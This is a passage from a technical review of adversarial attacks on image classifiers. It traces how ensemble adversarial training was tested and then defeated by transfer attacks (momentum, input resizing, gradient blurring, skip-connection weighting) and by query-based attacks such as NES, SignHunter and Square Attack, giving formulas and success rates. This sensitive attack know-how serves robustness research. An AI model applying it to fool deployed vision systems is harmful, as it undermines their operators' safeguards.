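For large networks, the discrepancy might be uninformative. Some network in the class may be able to tell images from A* apart from images from the training attacks, since perturbations leave recognisable traces, as the experiments with digit classifiers showed. In that case, h₁ can answer "cat" every time, while h₂ answers "cat" on the training attacks' images and "dog" on those from A*. The two agree on all of the training attacks' images and none of those from A*, so the discrepancy is 1, the largest possible value, and the bound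 allows any error rate.

The theorem therefore offers little independent support for the method. The method may still work, because the bound covers the worst pair of networks in the class and training may never come near that pair. Tramèr and colleagues said that stronger guarantees seemed out of reach for ImageNet and relied on experiments instead.

### Twenty transferred attacks on ImageNet

For the main test, they used three models that had played no part in training: Inception v4, a 50-layer ResNet v1 and a 101-layer ResNet v2. They ran five attacks on each model and on all three together, for a total of 20. Three of the five attacks were single-step (FGSM, Step-LL, and Step-LL with a random first step) and two were multi-step. Each attack altered 10,000 random test images by up to 16/256, and the main measure was the highest error rate that any of the 20 attacks caused.

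| Network | Error rate, clean images | Error rate, worst of 20 attacks | Success rate, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 51.2% | 37% |
| Inception v3, trained on its own examples | 22.0% | 40.8% | 24% |
| Inception v3, two fixed models added | 23.6% | 34.0% | 14% |
| Inception v3, three fixed models added | 24.2% | 33.4% | 12% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 44.4% | 31% |
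| Inception ResNet v2, trained on its own examples | 19.8% | 34.5% | 18% |
| Inception ResNet v2, two fixed models added | 20.2% | 27.0% | 9% |

The last column excludes the images that each network misclassified without any attack. Its values are approximate because the clean error rates come from the full test set.

Ordinary adversarial training already gave some protection against transferred examples, and adding examples made on the fixed models roughly halved the remaining success rate. For Inception ResNet v2, the worst of the 20 attacks succeeded on about 9% of images, compared with 31% for the undefended network. Under the worst attack, the share of images whose right label was not among the five highest-scoring classes fell from 17.8% to 7.9%.

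The test was demanding in some respects, because Tramèr and colleagues trained the attacker's models on the same photographs as the target and reported the most successful attack instead of an average. But that attack was a single method applied to every image. An attacker who chose the best of the 20 attacks separately for each image would do at least as well and probably better.

The held-out models were also close relatives of the fixed ones. The 101-layer ResNet v2 is a deeper version of the 50-layer network used to make examples for both Inception v3 networks, and Inception v4 is the successor of Inception v3. The test therefore shows that resistance carried over to new but related networks, not that it would extend to any model an attacker might choose.

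FGSM was the strongest method in the test. Multi-step attacks transferred less well, and attacking the three held-out models together was no better than attacking them one at a time. The results therefore depended on how badly the multi-step attacks of 2017 transferred. In a 2020 revision of the paper, Tramèr and colleagues noted that a newer transfer attack raised the error rate of every network in the table to at least 78%.

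Compared with ordinary training, using the fixed models added 16 to 22 errors per 1,000 clean photographs for Inception v3 and 6 per 1,000 for Inception ResNet v2. Even under the worst of the 20 attacks, the defence lowers Inception ResNet v2's error rate on attacked images by 17.4 percentage points, but it raises the rate on clean images by 0.6 points. If fewer than about 3% of incoming images are attacks, the undefended network therefore makes fewer mistakes overall. For Inception v3 with two fixed models, the threshold is about 9%. An operator may still prefer the defence below these thresholds if one successful attack matters more than many ordinary mistakes.

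Attackers who had the weights could still defeat the networks. Tramèr and colleagues say that multi-step attacks, and the single-step attack with a random first step, caused about as many errors on these networks as on the network trained only on its own adversarial examples. They did not print the figures for the new networks, but the older one had classified almost nothing correctly under the strongest multi-step attack. They argued that these attacks matter to a black-box defender only if they transfer.

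### Whether the number of fixed models matters

Adding fixed models decouples the training examples from the network being trained, so that network cannot weaken them, and also makes the examples more varied. Tramèr and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to decoupling, based on results from the two Inception v3 networks.

Using two fixed models instead of none lowered the highest error rate on transferred examples from 40.8% to 34.0%. Adding a third lowered it only to 33.4%, a difference that random variation in 10,000 test images could produce. The third model also raised the error rate under the network's own Step-LL attack from 30.0% to 43.3%, because a smaller share of the training examples now came from the network itself.

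The comparison is not conclusive, because the first two fixed models also added variety. Separating the effect of decoupling from that of variety would require training a network with examples from a single fixed model, preferably of the same design as the network. The examples would then be decoupled from the network being trained but hardly more varied. Tramèr and colleagues did this only with the handwritten digits of MNIST, using four network designs and testing each trained network with 12 transferred attacks.

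| Design | Own examples only | One fixed model of the same design | Three fixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (convolutional) | 10.8% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| B (convolutional, deletes random input pixels in training) | 8.9% | 6.8% | 8.8% |
| C (convolutional, different activation function) | 29.3% | 17.2% | 14.5% |
| D (fully connected) | 32.5% | 38.6% | 29.8% |

The figures are error rates under the worst of the 12 attacks. A single fixed model accounted for 4.2 of the 4.3 percentage points of improvement in design A and 12.1 of the 14.8 in design C, which supports the decoupling explanation. Design B had little gradient masking to begin with and gained little from either version.

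Design D is the exception. Using one fixed model raised its worst error rate, and only using three lowered it. Its average error rate over the 12 attacks also rose from 23.5% to 28.0% with one fixed model and fell to 15.6% with three. Tramèr and colleagues found that D stayed close to linear even after ordinary adversarial training, so its own single-step attack remained fairly accurate. Decoupling had less masking to remove, so it makes sense that the variety of fixed models mattered more. Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds best for networks that would otherwise learn to make their own single-step attack weak, as the ImageNet networks did.

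### The NIPS 2017 contest

In these experiments, the team that designed the defence also chose the attacks. In the second half of 2017, Google Brain ran a contest in which independent teams supplied the attacks. Some teams submitted programs that altered images, others submitted classifiers, and the organisers ran every attack program against every classifier. The attack programs could not query the classifiers. They had 500 seconds for each batch of 100 images, which ruled out very slow methods.

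The organisers collected new photographs so that nobody could have trained on them. They released 1,000 for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final. They labelled the photographs with a standard ImageNet classifier, and people then checked the labels. This method favours pictures that existing networks already classify correctly.

Tramèr and colleagues entered their Inception ResNet v2 network in the first development round, which closed on 1 August. It came first of 70 entries with an average accuracy of 95.3%, only 2.6 percentage points below its accuracy on the unaltered images. The next entry scored 89.9%. The other teams did not yet have the network's weights, so the round was a fair test of black-box security, but only against attacks prepared within about a month of the launch.

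The team then published the network, in a file dated 18 August. Other contestants could now compute its gradients or put it inside their own defences, and many did both. The final, which closed on 1 October, had 107 defences. Kurakin and colleagues' report on the contest gives the average accuracy and the accuracy against the most effective attack for only seven: the top five, the entry that did best against its most effective attack, and the published network alone. The table leaves out third and fifth place.

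| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy, most effective attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL: a network that removes the perturbation | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim: random resizing and padding, then the published network | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| erko: median filter, then several adversarially trained networks | 4 | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| Rafael Moraes: random changes, then the published network | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
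| The published network alone | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winner's average equals the published network's score in the first round by coincidence, since the attacks and images were different. The winning team, TSAIL, trained a second network to estimate the perturbation and subtract it before classification. Its training data also came from attacks on other models. The team altered 20,000 ImageNet photographs with single-step and multi-step attacks on many networks.

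Moraes's entry had the highest worst-case accuracy of all 107 entries but ranked only 24th. It changed each image at random before passing it to the published network, and it took no longer to run than that network alone.

Tramèr and colleagues observe that the defences built on their training method held up better against the most effective attack than the winner did. That is true of the three in the table, but the published network on its own had the lowest figure there, at 1.9%, so much of the difference must have come from the processing that other teams put in front of it. The three untargeted attacks that the contest report describes in detail all used the published network's gradients, computed without the random changes or filters those teams had added.

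Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who entered as "erko", had run a test that shows the effect. He used a group of four adversarially trained networks, including the published one, to make adversarial examples with changes of up to 16 brightness steps. The published network misclassified 94.4% of them. Smoothing the images first with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of a small neighbourhood, reduced the error rate to 30.6%. The filter raised the error rate from 23.8% to 30.6% on examples made on seven ordinary networks.

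The filter therefore disrupted attacks tuned to the published network but gave no protection against transferred ones. An attacker who knows about a filter can include it when computing gradients, and Kurakin and colleagues note that defences of this kind have failed against such attackers. The iyswim team reported that its random resizing and padding still gave some protection when attackers knew about it. The 53.6% for Moraes's entry is a worst case over only the attacks that teams submitted, none of which had access to his defence.

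## Late 2017 onwards: stronger transfer attacks on the released models

Teams in the final of the NIPS contest could download the published network and compute its gradients, so its poor result there did not show how well it resisted attackers who lacked its weights. Dong, Liao and colleagues, whose team had won both attack tracks at the contest, tested black-box attacks on all three ensemble-trained ImageNet networks in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017). They claimed to be the first to show that these networks were vulnerable to black-box attacks too.

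The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that seven networks all labelled correctly. Four of the networks were ordinary: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception ResNet v2 and a 152-layer ResNet v2. The other three were "ens3", "ens4" and the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 that had entered the contest. The budget was 16/255. Because the networks made no errors on these photographs before the attack, their error rate under attack is the same as the attack's success rate.

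### Why more steps transferred worse

Dong and colleagues made adversarial examples on the ordinary Inception ResNet v2 and tested them on the ensemble-trained version. Examples made with a single FGSM step fooled it 7.5% of the time, and those made with ten smaller steps fooled it 5.8% of the time. On the source network itself, ten steps worked better than one, with success rates of 99.6% and 55.3%.

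They attribute this to the multi-step attack overfitting the source network. Different networks have similar boundaries between classes, but each also has its own irregularities, such as small pockets around an image where it gives a wrong label and other networks do not. An attack that follows one network's gradient closely can easily end in such a pocket. FGSM takes only one step, so it cannot fit these irregularities, but it often fails even on the source network.

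In this account, making an adversarial example resembles training a model. The attacker adjusts pixels instead of weights, the source networks serve as the training data, and success on an unseen network corresponds to accuracy on new data. Attackers adapted remedies that engineers already used against overfitting in ordinary training, including momentum, more data, and random changes to the training images.

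### Momentum

An ordinary multi-step attack decides each move from the latest gradient alone. Dong and colleagues' version keeps a running total of the gradients and moves according to the sign of the total:

g₍ₜ₊₁₎ = μ·gₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁

x₍ₜ₊₁₎ = xₜ + α·sign(g₍ₜ₊₁₎)

The total g starts at zero. The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and dividing by it keeps one unusually large gradient from dominating the total. With T steps, α is ε/T, so no value can change by more than ε overall. The decay factor μ controls how much earlier gradients count. Setting μ to 0 gives the ordinary multi-step attack. A μ of 1 worked best in their tests, and it gives every gradient so far the same weight.

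Suppose that the normalised gradient for one brightness value is 0.5, −0.2, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.2 over five steps, in arbitrary units. With a budget of 16 and ten steps in all, each move is 1.6. The ordinary attack moves the value up, down, up, down and up, so it finishes 1.6 above where it started. With μ = 1, the running total is 0.5, 0.3, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6. It is always positive, so the attack moves the value up five times, to 8 above the start.

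Dong and colleagues confirmed that momentum makes successive moves more alike, and they argue that this steadiness lets the attack move past the pockets specific to the source model. They also mention a simpler explanation, that steadier moves produce a larger total change to the image, as in the example. The two explanations are hard to separate because an attack that keeps reversing itself also wastes much of its budget.

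Adding momentum to the attack crafted on the ordinary Inception ResNet v2 raised its success rate from 8.9% to 26.1% on ens3, from 7.8% to 20.9% on ens4, and from 5.8% to 15.7% on the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2. Dong and colleagues still considered the attack ineffective against these three networks. The same attack fooled the ordinary Inception v3 69.8% of the time.

### Attacking several networks at once

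Attacking several source networks at once corresponds to training on more data. To attack K networks together, Dong and colleagues averaged their logits,

l(x) = Σₖ wₖ·lₖ(x), with weights wₖ that add up to 1,

and computed the loss and its gradient from the average. They also tried averaging the probabilities or the losses. When they attacked three ordinary networks with momentum and sent the results to the ordinary Inception v3, averaged logits succeeded 87.9% of the time, compared with 83.3% for probabilities and 81.9% for losses.

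They held out each ensemble-trained network in turn as the target and crafted the attack on the other six networks, using 20 steps. With momentum, the success rate was 37.6% on ens3, 40.3% on ens4 and 23.3% on Inception ResNet v2. They base their claim to be first on these results.

Two of the six source networks in each test were ensemble-trained. This is within the rules Tramèr and colleagues set, since their attacker knows the training procedure and could train similar networks, but it makes the test easier for the attacker than using only ordinary sources. Tramèr and colleagues had reported that ens3 was not vulnerable to examples made on ens4, so a closely related source network had not been enough for their attacks to succeed.

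They had also found no benefit in attacking several networks together. Dong and colleagues' results suggest that this is because a single step is too crude to reliably fool six networks at once. One FGSM step against six networks fooled those networks only 36.2% of the time. It fooled the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 only 6.4% of the time, no better than FGSM against one network. Extra source networks therefore help only attacks that take several steps.

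Dong and colleagues then repeated the test with a limit on the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of squared changes) instead of on the largest change to any one value. They set the limit to the size of a change that alters every value by 16, so the attacker could change some values by more if others changed by less. The success rates rose to 59.8%, 66.5% and 56.4%. Higher rates are to be expected, because this limit permits every perturbation that the usual budget permits and many others. But the increase means that the networks' resistance depended heavily on the kind of change they had been trained on.

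Weighting the sources equally may not be the best choice. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, found that networks with more similar designs have more similar gradients. If most of the sources are similar, a plain average can obscure useful information from the others. Their attack therefore tries a step along each source's gradient, measures how much it raises the other sources' losses, and gives more weight to sources whose steps raise those losses more. It also removes the gradient at positions where the sources disagree strongly. Their targets included vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, as well as the convolutional networks used in most earlier tests. On CIFAR-10, a data set of small colour pictures, their attack improved on an earlier ensemble attack by more than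 15% on average.

### Resizing, shifting and dimming the image

Random changes to training images make it harder for a network to memorise details. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to attacks. Before computing each gradient, with probability one half, the attack resizes the 299 by 299 image to a random width between 299 and 329 pixels and places it at random on a 330 by 330 background of zeros. It computes the gradient through this transformation, so the gradient still applies to the original pixels. A perturbation that works only when every pixel is in one exact position will do badly in many of the steps.

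Xie's team had used the same transformation in the defence that placed second in the contest. It disrupts perturbations tuned to exact pixel positions, and using it in an attack produces perturbations that are less sensitive to position.

Xie and colleagues tested attacks with a budget of 15/255 on 5,000 photographs that the same seven networks classified correctly. The 152-layer ResNet was their best single source for attacking the ensemble-trained networks.

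| Attack from the 152-layer ResNet | ens3 | ens4 | Inception ResNet v2, ensemble-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 12.4% | 11.0% | 6.0% |
| Multi-step | 5.4% | 4.6% | 2.8% |
| Multi-step with resizing | 13.0% | 11.1% | 6.9% |
| Multi-step with momentum | 18.2% | 15.2% | 9.0% |
| Multi-step with both | 35.2% | 29.4% | 19.0% |

Resizing alone brought the multi-step attack's success rate back up to about that of a single-step attack. Resizing and momentum together came close to Dong and colleagues' results on ens3 and Inception ResNet v2, but with only one ordinary source network. Dong and colleagues had used six, two of them ensemble-trained. With several source networks, Xie and colleagues' attack had an average success rate of 73.0% against the contest's top defences and official baselines, 6.6 points higher than the winning contest attack.

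*The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that input transformations stop being broadly helpful to attackers when the source network is itself robust, and that resizing accounts for most of the harm. Attackers who use ordinary networks as sources avoid this problem. It is less clear whether the problem would affect attackers who use ens3 or ens4, since these networks have little resistance to multi-step attacks on their own gradients.

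A 2019 attack by Dong and others aims to average the gradient over many slightly shifted copies of the image. Computing a gradient for each shift in a 7 by 7 grid would take 49 computations per step. The attack instead assumes that a small shift hardly changes the gradient, computes it once, and averages shifted copies of that gradient. This amounts to blurring it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization*, write the step as

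x₍ₜ₊₁₎ = xₜ + α·sign(W ∗ ∇ₓL)

where W is a grid of weights that are largest in the centre and ∗ stands for the blurring operation. If three neighbouring entries of the gradient are 5, −1 and 4, and the weights are ¼, ½ and ¼, the middle entry becomes 1.25 − 0.5 + 1, or 1.75. The attack now raises the middle pixel along with its neighbours instead of lowering it. The resulting perturbation has larger patches of the same sign and less fine detail.

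Another method, from 2020, averages the loss over dimmed copies of the image. Wang and colleagues used five copies, dividing the brightness by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so each step takes five gradient computations.

Wang and colleagues tested resizing, shifting and dimming combined with momentum, at a budget of 16 steps. Attack images made on the ordinary Inception ResNet v2 with momentum alone fooled ens3, ens4 and the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 21.6%, 17.2% and 11.5% of the time. Adding the three transformations raised these rates to 76.0%, 71.5% and 70.2%.

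Shifting seems to have contributed the most to this increase. Resizing cannot explain most of it, because it had added only 6 to 10 points from the same source in Xie and colleagues' tests. Their combination of momentum and resizing had succeeded on 14.3% of images when transferred from Inception v3 to ens3. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an attack that added shifting and a refined form of momentum, but apparently not dimming, reached 53.7%, and all three transformations with ordinary momentum reached 64.1%. The comparison is rough, since the budgets and photographs differed slightly, but Wang and colleagues also say that shifting helps especially against adversarially trained networks. One possible reason is that these networks had trained on the fine-grained patterns of single-step attacks, and a blurred perturbation looks less like those patterns.

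### Skip connections and the 2020 revision

Residual networks consist of blocks that add something to their input instead of replacing it. If z is the input to a block, its output is z + f(z), and the route that carries z forward unchanged is a skip connection. When an attacker computes the gradient backwards through the block, f contributes its own slope and the skip connection contributes 1. In 2020, Wu and four co-authors proposed multiplying the contribution of f by a factor γ between 0 and 1. In a simplified network with two blocks whose slopes are a and b, the gradient becomes

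(1 + γa)(1 + γb) = 1 + γ(a + b) + γ²ab

With γ = 0.5, the part that passes through both functions has a quarter of its usual weight, and the part that uses only skip connections keeps its full weight. The idea is that the gradient along the skip connections is less specific to the source network. The attacker needs a source with skip connections, such as a ResNet, but the target can have any design.

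In April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues revised their paper to account for the new attacks. They called Wu's attack the best to date and reported that it reduced the accuracy of their most robust ImageNet network, the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, to 22% at 16/255. The same network classified 79.8% of unaltered images correctly, so the attack succeeded on about 72% of those. The strongest of their own 20 attacks in 2017 had succeeded on about 9%.

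Tramèr and colleagues also changed the abstract in 2020. In the July 2018 version, they had written that the method yields models with "strong robustness to black-box attacks". They changed "strong" to "stronger", claiming only an improvement over other training. They kept the sentence about winning the contest's first round, but added that more elaborate black-box attacks could significantly improve transfer and reduce their models' accuracy.

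Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2018 test on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which the attacker trained a neural network to generate perturbations. Ensemble-trained classifiers resisted these well, often better than classifiers trained on multi-step examples. However, the images in these tests were much smaller than ImageNet's, and the most damaging attacks on ImageNet were of a different kind.

### Four ordinary source networks

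Wang and colleagues' attack with momentum and all three transformations was most effective when it used four source networks at once: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception ResNet v2 and a 101-layer ResNet. None had any adversarial training. The attack succeeded on 91.3% of images against ens3, 90.1% against ens4 and 86.6% against the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2. It took ten steps per image, and each step computed gradients for five dimmed copies on each of the four networks, or about 200 gradient computations in total. It sent no queries to the target.

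This was only the baseline for their own method, which gives the attack a better starting value for the momentum. Momentum is unreliable in the first few steps because it sums only a few gradients. Their program therefore takes five trial steps, each ten times the usual size, then discards the altered image and starts the real attack with the accumulated momentum.

| Attack | Source networks | Budget | ens3 | ens4 | Inception ResNet v2, ensemble-trained |
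|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum (Dong and colleagues) | Inception ResNet v2 | 16/255 | 26.1% | 20.9% | 15.7% |
| Momentum (Dong and colleagues) | Six, two of them ensemble-trained | 16/255 | 37.6% | 40.3% | 23.3% |
| Momentum and resizing (Xie and colleagues) | ResNet, 152 layers | 15/255 | 35.2% | 29.4% | 19.0% |
| Momentum and three transformations (Wang and colleagues) | Four ordinary networks | 16/255 | 91.3% | 90.1% | 86.6% |
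| The same with trial steps (Wang and colleagues) | Four ordinary networks | 16/255 | 98.0% | 97.2% | 95.0% |

Adding variance tuning, which corrects each gradient using gradients computed at nearby points, brought the best results to 98.9%, 98.6% and 97.6%. At these rates, an attacker without the weights does nearly as well as one who has them.

The contest's best defences did no better. The baseline attack succeeded 90.8% of the time against the winning entry and 88.1% against the runner-up. The runner-up applies Xie's random resizing to images before passing them to the released Inception ResNet v2, but the resizing made that network no harder to fool.

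No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to include results for these three networks. The latest figures are in the July 2024 revision of Wang and colleagues' paper, which also includes more recent targets. With the same four sources, the baseline attack fooled four undefended networks of newer designs, including vision transformers, between 72.0% and 83.4% of the time. All four were harder to fool than any of the ensemble-trained networks, probably because the sources were all convolutional networks and their examples transferred less well to such different designs. The attack fooled two other adversarially trained networks only 25.7% and 20.6% of the time.

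### The same designs with and without the defence

Tramèr and colleagues maintained in 2020 that their training still improved robustness to the new attacks. They reported only that the error rate was at least 78% for every network, which gives little indication of the size of the improvement. Wang and colleagues attacked ordinary and ensemble-trained networks of the same design, so their results allow a more direct comparison. The success rates below are for examples made on Inception v4 alone.

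| Attack | Inception v3, ordinary | Inception v3, ens3 | Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | Inception ResNet v2, ensemble-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 56.3% | 16.4% | 46.7% | 7.6% |
| With three transformations | 87.2% | 72.2% | 83.3% | 57.3% |
| With variance tuning as well | 89.7% | 78.1% | 86.3% | 67.5% |
| With trial steps as well | 97.0% | 88.3% | 95.5% | 79.4% |

The defence helped against all of these attacks, as Tramèr and colleagues said. But its benefit shrank as the attacks improved, from about 40 percentage points to 9 for Inception v3 and from 39 to 16 for Inception ResNet v2. An operator who measured the benefit with the momentum attack would have greatly overestimated it.

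The theorem about future attackers did not protect against this, because it covered only attacks not "much stronger" than those used in training. If the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2's error rate in training was close to its 27.0% under the 2017 attacks, the bound's remaining terms must add up to at least about 0.5 for the bound to hold at the 78% error rate under Wu's attack. A bound that loose would still hold if the network misclassified most attacked images.

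Attacks also transferred from a design that the network had encountered in training. One of the two fixed models used to train it was an ordinary Inception ResNet v2, attacked with a single step. Wang and colleagues ran their strongest attack on an ordinary Inception ResNet v2 alone, with the same limit of 16 brightness steps, and the resulting examples fooled the ensemble-trained network 91.0% of the time. The network had learned to resist the perturbations that one simple method found on that design, but not those found by a more thorough search.

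## 2017 onwards: attacks that read the scores

Many deployed classifiers return scores when queried, but transfer attacks do not use these scores. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) attacked neural networks using only the returned scores, without a second model.

Tramèr and colleagues foresaw such attacks but left testing their defence against them to future work. They wrote that an attacker who receives confidence scores could estimate the target's gradient from differences between scores and then run the single-step attack with a random first step. They also noted that a model inside a larger system, such as a self-driving car, may have no interface that an attacker can query.

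### The scores after ensemble adversarial training

Ensemble adversarial training changes a network's weights but is not designed to hide anything. The trained network returns a score for every class, and these scores determine its label.

Ensemble adversarial training affects how well a small change in the scores predicts the result of a larger change to the input. Tramèr and colleagues measured this by dividing the loss after one gradient step by the loss after a multi-step attack.

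| Network | Ordinary | Trained on its own examples | Ensemble-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 19% | 7% | 13% (ens3), 18% (ens4) |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 17% | 8% | 14% |

Single-step training had made the gradient a much worse guide, and adding fixed models reversed much of this effect. The gradient of the network ens4 was almost as good a guide as an ordinary network's. Ens4 also generated the smallest share of its own training examples, so a misleading gradient would have helped it least during training.

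A second check compared two gradient steps with a random step followed by one gradient step. On the Inception v3 trained only on its own examples, starting with the random step produced a higher error rate (64.8% against 58.3%), so the network's gradient at the original image was worse than a random direction. On the ensemble-trained networks, two gradient steps did better, as they do on ordinary networks. But this check detects only severe masking. Two gradient steps also did better on the Inception ResNet v2 trained on its own examples (41.6% against 37.5%), even though its ratio was only 8%.

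These results suggest that ensemble adversarial training may make the scores more useful to an attacker than ordinary single-step adversarial training does. An attacker who compares the scores of two nearly identical pictures measures the same local slope that a white-box attacker would compute. If that slope points the wrong way, it misleads both attackers, so masking gives some accidental protection against attacks that probe with small steps. A defence that reduces masking removes some of that protection. Testing this inference would require running the same score-based attack on both kinds of network.

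Another measurement by Tramèr and colleagues suggests the opposite. Around each of 500 correctly classified images, they searched for up to 100 perturbations, all at right angles to one another, that fooled the network. On the ordinary Inception v3, they found more than 50 for 30% of the images. On ens3, they found a large number for only a small fraction of the images. If fewer perturbations fool the network, an attacker should need more queries to find one, however informative the scores are. But the search covered only directions aligned with the network's own gradient, so it could have missed others.

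### One brightness value at a time

The simplest way to estimate a gradient from scores is to submit two pictures for each brightness value, one with the value raised by a small amount δ and one with it lowered:

gᵢ ≈ [f(x + δeᵢ) − f(x − δeᵢ)] / (2δ)

Here f is the score the attacker wants to change, such as the margin, and eᵢ means that only value i moves. Suppose the margin is 0.998 after raising one value by one brightness step and 1.004 after lowering it by one step. The slope is −0.003 per step, so the attacker should raise that value.

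A colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 brightness values, and *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) calculates that one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, two for each value. The attacker can cut this to about half by raising each value in turn and comparing the result with that for the unchanged picture, which needs only one query per gradient. Even so, a ten-step attack would take about 2.7 million queries.

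The ZOO attack avoids computing full gradients by working on one value at a time, using two queries to estimate its slope and then changing it immediately. It also restricts the perturbation to fewer dimensions and concentrates on the values that seem most important. Even so, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, put the number of queries needed to attack an ImageNet classifier this way in the hundreds of thousands, while Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, give an average of more than two million.

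In *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Bhagoji, He and colleagues looked for ways to stop the number of queries from growing with the number of pixels. One was to group the brightness values at random and measure one slope per group. Another was to measure slopes only along the main directions in which pictures differ.

### Random directions

An attacker can also move every value at once, in a random direction u, and measure how the score changes. Multiplying each direction by its measured slope and averaging over n directions gives an estimate of the whole gradient:

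ĝ = (1/n) Σⱼ uⱼ · [f(x + δuⱼ) − f(x − δuⱼ)] / (2δ)

In a picture with just two brightness values, the score's true slopes might be 3 and −1. Along the direction (1, 1), the score then has slope 2, which contributes (2, 2). Along (1, −1) it has slope 4, which contributes (4, −4). The average of the two contributions is (3, −1), the exact gradient.

The estimate is very rough because it uses far fewer directions than there are values (268,203). Fifty directions, which take 100 queries, typically give an estimate with a similarity of about 0.014 to the true gradient, where 1 means the same direction. If all the slopes are about equally steep, only about 50.5% of the signs are correct, compared with 50% from guessing.

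An attack can succeed with only a rough estimate of the gradient. Ilyas and colleagues set a random 20% of the gradient's signs correctly and chose the rest at random, so about 60% were right. A single step with a budget of 0.05 (about 13 brightness levels) then left more than 60% of ImageNet pictures misclassified. An attacker with a much worse estimate can take many small steps, re-estimating the gradient each time, so that the small gains add up.

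*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* introduced the best-known version, NES (natural evolution strategies), which draws the directions from a normal distribution. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, when queries are few compared with pixels, NES gives nearly the same gradient estimate as least squares, which is the best method for an attacker with no prior knowledge of the gradient.

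Attackers know something about the gradient before they query the model. Ilyas and colleagues found that gradients at successive steps of an attack had a similarity of about 0.9, and that neighbouring pixels tended to have similar gradient values. Their "bandits" attack therefore carries its estimate over from one step to the next and estimates one value for each square tile of pixels. On an ordinary Inception v3, with a limit of 10,000 queries, it failed on 4.6% of images, compared with 22.2% for NES. Its successful attacks took 1,117 queries on average, compared with 1,735 for NES.

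### Searching for the signs alone

A single-step attack uses only the sign of each slope, so measuring how steep the slopes are wastes queries. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, built SignHunter, an attack that looks for the signs directly. It starts with a guess, such as raising every value by the whole budget, and computes the loss from the returned scores. It then reverses the signs across the whole picture, then in each half, then in each quarter, and so on. After each reversal it queries the model again and undoes the reversal if the loss has fallen.

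Suppose a picture has four brightness values, and raising each one by the full budget changes the loss by 4, 3, −2 and −1 respectively. If these effects add up, the search goes as follows.

| Query | Signs submitted | Change in loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | + + + + | 4 | Keep |
| Reverse all | − − − − | −4 | Undo |
| Reverse first half | − − + + | −10 | Undo |
| Reverse second half | + + − − | 10 | Keep |

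The search finds all four signs in four queries only because neighbouring values happen to need the same sign. In the worst case, SignHunter has to work down to single values, which takes about twice as many queries as there are values. By then, according to Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's proof, it does at least as well as FGSM with access to the weights, provided the measured differences approximate the slopes well.

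It usually succeeds long before that. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly compared it with three other attacks on an ordinary Inception v3, using 1,000 images, a budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Failure rate | Average queries, successes only | Average queries, failures counted as 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 26% | 1,536 | 3,737 |
| ZO-SignSGD (signs of random-direction estimates) | 23% | 1,055 | 3,112 |
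| Bandits | 7% | 1,010 | 1,639 |
| SignHunter | 2% | 579 | 767 |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because an attack that fails on hard images looks efficient if only its successes are counted. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tuned the rival attacks themselves, and some of the results on smaller images look suspicious, such as the bandits attack failing on 95% of CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet, however, the failure rates they report for NES and bandits are close to those Ilyas and colleagues published.

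### Random search

Some attacks never estimate a slope or a sign, and simply keep a changed picture if its scores are better.

The Square Attack, from 2019, is the standard example. It first covers the picture with thin vertical stripes, raising or lowering each by the full budget. At each step it picks a random square, sets each colour channel inside it to the full budget above or below its original value, again at random, and submits the result. It keeps the new square if the margin has fallen. The squares start large and shrink, so early queries test broad patterns and later ones refine them.

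GenAttack (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) keeps a population of changed pictures and aims at one chosen wrong class. It rates each picture by the logarithm of that class's probability minus the logarithm of the sum of all the other probabilities. It carries the best picture unchanged into the next round. To make the others, it picks pairs of parents, favouring higher-rated pictures, takes each brightness value from one parent or the other, and adds small random changes. On an ordinary Inception v3, GenAttack needed 237 times fewer queries than ZOO.

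In their 2023 survey of black-box attacks, Suya and colleagues conclude that attacks without gradient estimation tend to work better when the perturbation budget is fixed, especially when the budget limits the change to each brightness value. Gradient estimation works better when the attacker wants the smallest possible change. Random search also works on models that have no gradient, such as random forests.

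### Why a long step can see past masking

Alzantot and colleagues argue that gradient masking does not affect GenAttack because it does not use gradients. How far an attack probes from the original image seems to matter more than whether it estimates a gradient. A masked network's slope is misleading close to the image, but its scores further away still reveal the adversarial examples there.

SignHunter is presented as a way to estimate gradient signs, but every image it submits differs from the original by the full perturbation budget. It therefore compares losses at the distance where the adversarial examples are, so small irregularities in the loss near the original image have little effect on the comparison.

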